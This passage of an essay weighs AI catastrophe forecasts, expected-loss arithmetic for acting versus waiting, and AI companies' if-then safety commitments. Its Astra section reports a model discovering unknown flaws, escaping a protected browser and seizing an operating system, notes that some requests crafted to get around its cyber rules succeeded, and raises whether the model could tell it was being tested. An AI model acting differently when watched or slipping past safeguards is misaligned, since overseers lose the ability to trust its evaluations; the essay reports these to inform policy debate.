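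Another commenter on the essay noticed that the probability of a catastrophe doesn't measure what a policy would achieve. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and we were sure to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be near zero, but we would still need to deflect it. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because governments had started to take notice. If a government then did nothing because the estimates were lower, it would remove the reason for lowering them.

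Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she replied to the essay, defends numerical forecasts. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words that listeners interpret differently. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some articles said that it probably or definitely wouldn't, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Over the same weeks, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent to 45 and then to 70. The example shows that a change in a forecast is much easier to see in numbers than in words, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction, because wars have precedents.

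Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. People learned from the number how worried she was, which they would not have if she had only called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor instead take her statement as a sign that numbers communicate badly, because it bewildered experts.

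### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Some writers go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and treat uncertainty itself as reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" and criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for it. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should go ahead with developing it.

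Alexander argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and we would worry. He then tries to find a version of Cowen's argument that works. One version starts from a low probability of danger because inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, but someone could just as well compare AI to the appearance of a more intelligent species and say that the earlier human species all died out. Another gives extinction a 1 percent chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anyone can shrink that figure by inventing more outcomes.

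Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, that a statement nobody knows anything about should get 50 percent, has a similar fault. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill half of us" and "AI will kill no one" can't each have a 50 percent chance. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for AI, where he gives extinction 33 percent after a lot of thought. His criticism of Cowen holds without the rule, because a person who says the danger is too remote to act on has made an estimate and can be asked to justify it.

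### Worrying before the evidence arrives

When a better AI model comes out, many people become more worried about AI, including some who had expected the model to be that good. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, noticed this in himself and wrote about it in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

His main example was GPT-6, which was still years away. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and that you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Your estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. But before you have seen a frightening model, you might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise your estimate only to 20 percent, which gives 18 percent overall. If seeing one would in fact raise it to 50 percent, your estimate today is 24 points too low.

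The mistake could cost you money. Suppose you agree now that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, you will sell someone a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you by then. When the time comes, you think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

Even if you will probably be more worried later, the law of expected evidence requires you to raise your estimate now only if the average of your possible later estimates, including the reassuring ones, is higher than today's. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an example in which it isn't higher. You are in a boat, with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without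 seeing a sign, and your risk will rise to 10 percent. But there is a 20 percent chance that you will see the sign and your risk will fall to zero. The average is still 8 percent, so you don't need to raise your estimate now.

Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely this century, and probably safe, should expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer. If her estimate of the risk rises from 8 percent to 50 percent just because AGI is arriving when she expected, her original estimate was wrong.

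You also need to trust your later judgment before you adopt it now. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash is likely once she is on board, but that gives her no reason to think so today. Carlsmith says that deciding whether to trust your future self is a judgment call. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more of it, and he thinks he should also trust that self if it turns out to be calmer.

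Joe Carlsmith found that he had been giving AI catastrophe a lower probability than he believed. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Together, these implied a less than 8 percent chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

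If a politician says "I'll take this seriously when I see an AI do that", and she expects to see it within five years, she should already be taking it fairly seriously. But she might still be right to wait before acting, since she will know more in five years.

### When waiting is cheaper

Whether to wait depends on how much is lost by acting and how likely a warning is. Suppose acting now means a loss of 1 unit and removes the danger. A catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, and there is a 5 percent chance of one if nobody acts. People who wait will act only if they get a warning. If the danger is real, there is an 80 percent chance that the warning comes in time. If it isn't, there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm leads them to act and lose 1 unit unnecessarily.

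cost of waiting = 0.05 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 1.14

Acting now is slightly better, because its loss is 1. If a timely warning precedes a real danger 90 percent of the time, waiting is better, with an expected loss of about 0.64. The two options are equally good when that rate is about 83 percent.

The next table changes only the chance of catastrophe. It uses the tournament medians for superforecasters (0.38 percent) and AI experts (3 percent), and the final median of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration (20 percent).

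| Chance of catastrophe | Cost of waiting if warnings come 50% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3% | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 2.62 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 10.18 | 4.24 | 2.26 |

With these figures, someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent should wait even if warnings are unreliable, and someone who puts it at 20 percent should act now even if warnings are reliable. The reliability of warnings changes the decision only for people whose estimates fall in between. People disagree about how likely a timely warning is, and any estimate has to include the chance that people understand the warning and respond.

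The losses assigned here are only illustrative, and other assumptions can reverse the answer. If acting works only half the time, whether early or late, the expected loss in the first example is 3.5 for acting now (1 for the action and 2.5 for the remaining danger) and about 3.14 for waiting, so waiting is better. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 10,000 because it also prevents all future generations, even the person at 0.38 percent with 90 percent reliable warnings should act now. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, and they worry about it because once the loss is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any policy.

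The calculation also counts the losses from acting only once, although a pause in AI development would cause further losses every year, including any delays to medical discoveries. Acting in a hurry after a warning may be more expensive and less effective, but waiting may also give people time to find a cheaper remedy. Finally, a single figure for the losses doesn't show who bears them, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for asking governments to justify themselves.

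### Promising to act at a threshold

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, or how likely it is, can still agree on what to do if a particular sign appears. AI companies have made promises of this kind, called *if-then commitments*. A company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that ability would require, then tests its models for it. An optimist who doubts that models will ever have the ability gives up little by agreeing.

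Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, when its models could do little besides chat. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger protection against its misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies.

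OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by doing either of two things without human help: finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turning them into working attacks, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, Astra.

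On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

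OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. But the threshold didn't stop the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, announces the launch two days after the declaration. The policy allows a release if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself decided that they were. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its rules on cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for the previous model, so about one in 12 still got past that layer of protection. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model targeted off-limits systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging unless Astra could tell that it was being tested.

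The August announcement is the more promising part of this episode, because OpenAI responded before it was certain. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a danger will have more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. In the example with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, suppose this raises the chance of a timely warning from 80 to 90 percent but triples the false alarm rate to 30 percent. The expected loss from waiting still falls from 1.14 to 0.83.

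By then, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available before such trials end. Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards when in doubt, but it couldn't use results like these to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

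Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

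Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The second view goes too far, since Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards for some models in May 2025, as its policy required. But the company dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been expensive. Anthropic (2026) notes in its record of changes to the policy that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgment at the time.

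The new policy is also still ambiguous. One threshold is AI that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in the abilities of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Even a clear definition can be hard to apply. In February the company had written that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

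Unreliable promises weaken the case for waiting. Suppose tests detect a real danger in time 90 percent of the time, but the company keeps its promise to act only 60 percent of the time. A real danger then leads to timely action only 54 percent of the time, and in the 5 percent example the expected loss from waiting is about 2.4, more than twice the loss from acting now. So critics who would rather wait for evidence have a strong reason to want promises that companies can't withdraw.

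According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, outside bodies would judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. A government that restricted models when they crossed a set threshold would meet some of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, because it could point to what a model had done in a test instead of to a forecast of extinction. It would still have to explain why the test result indicated enough danger to justify the restriction.
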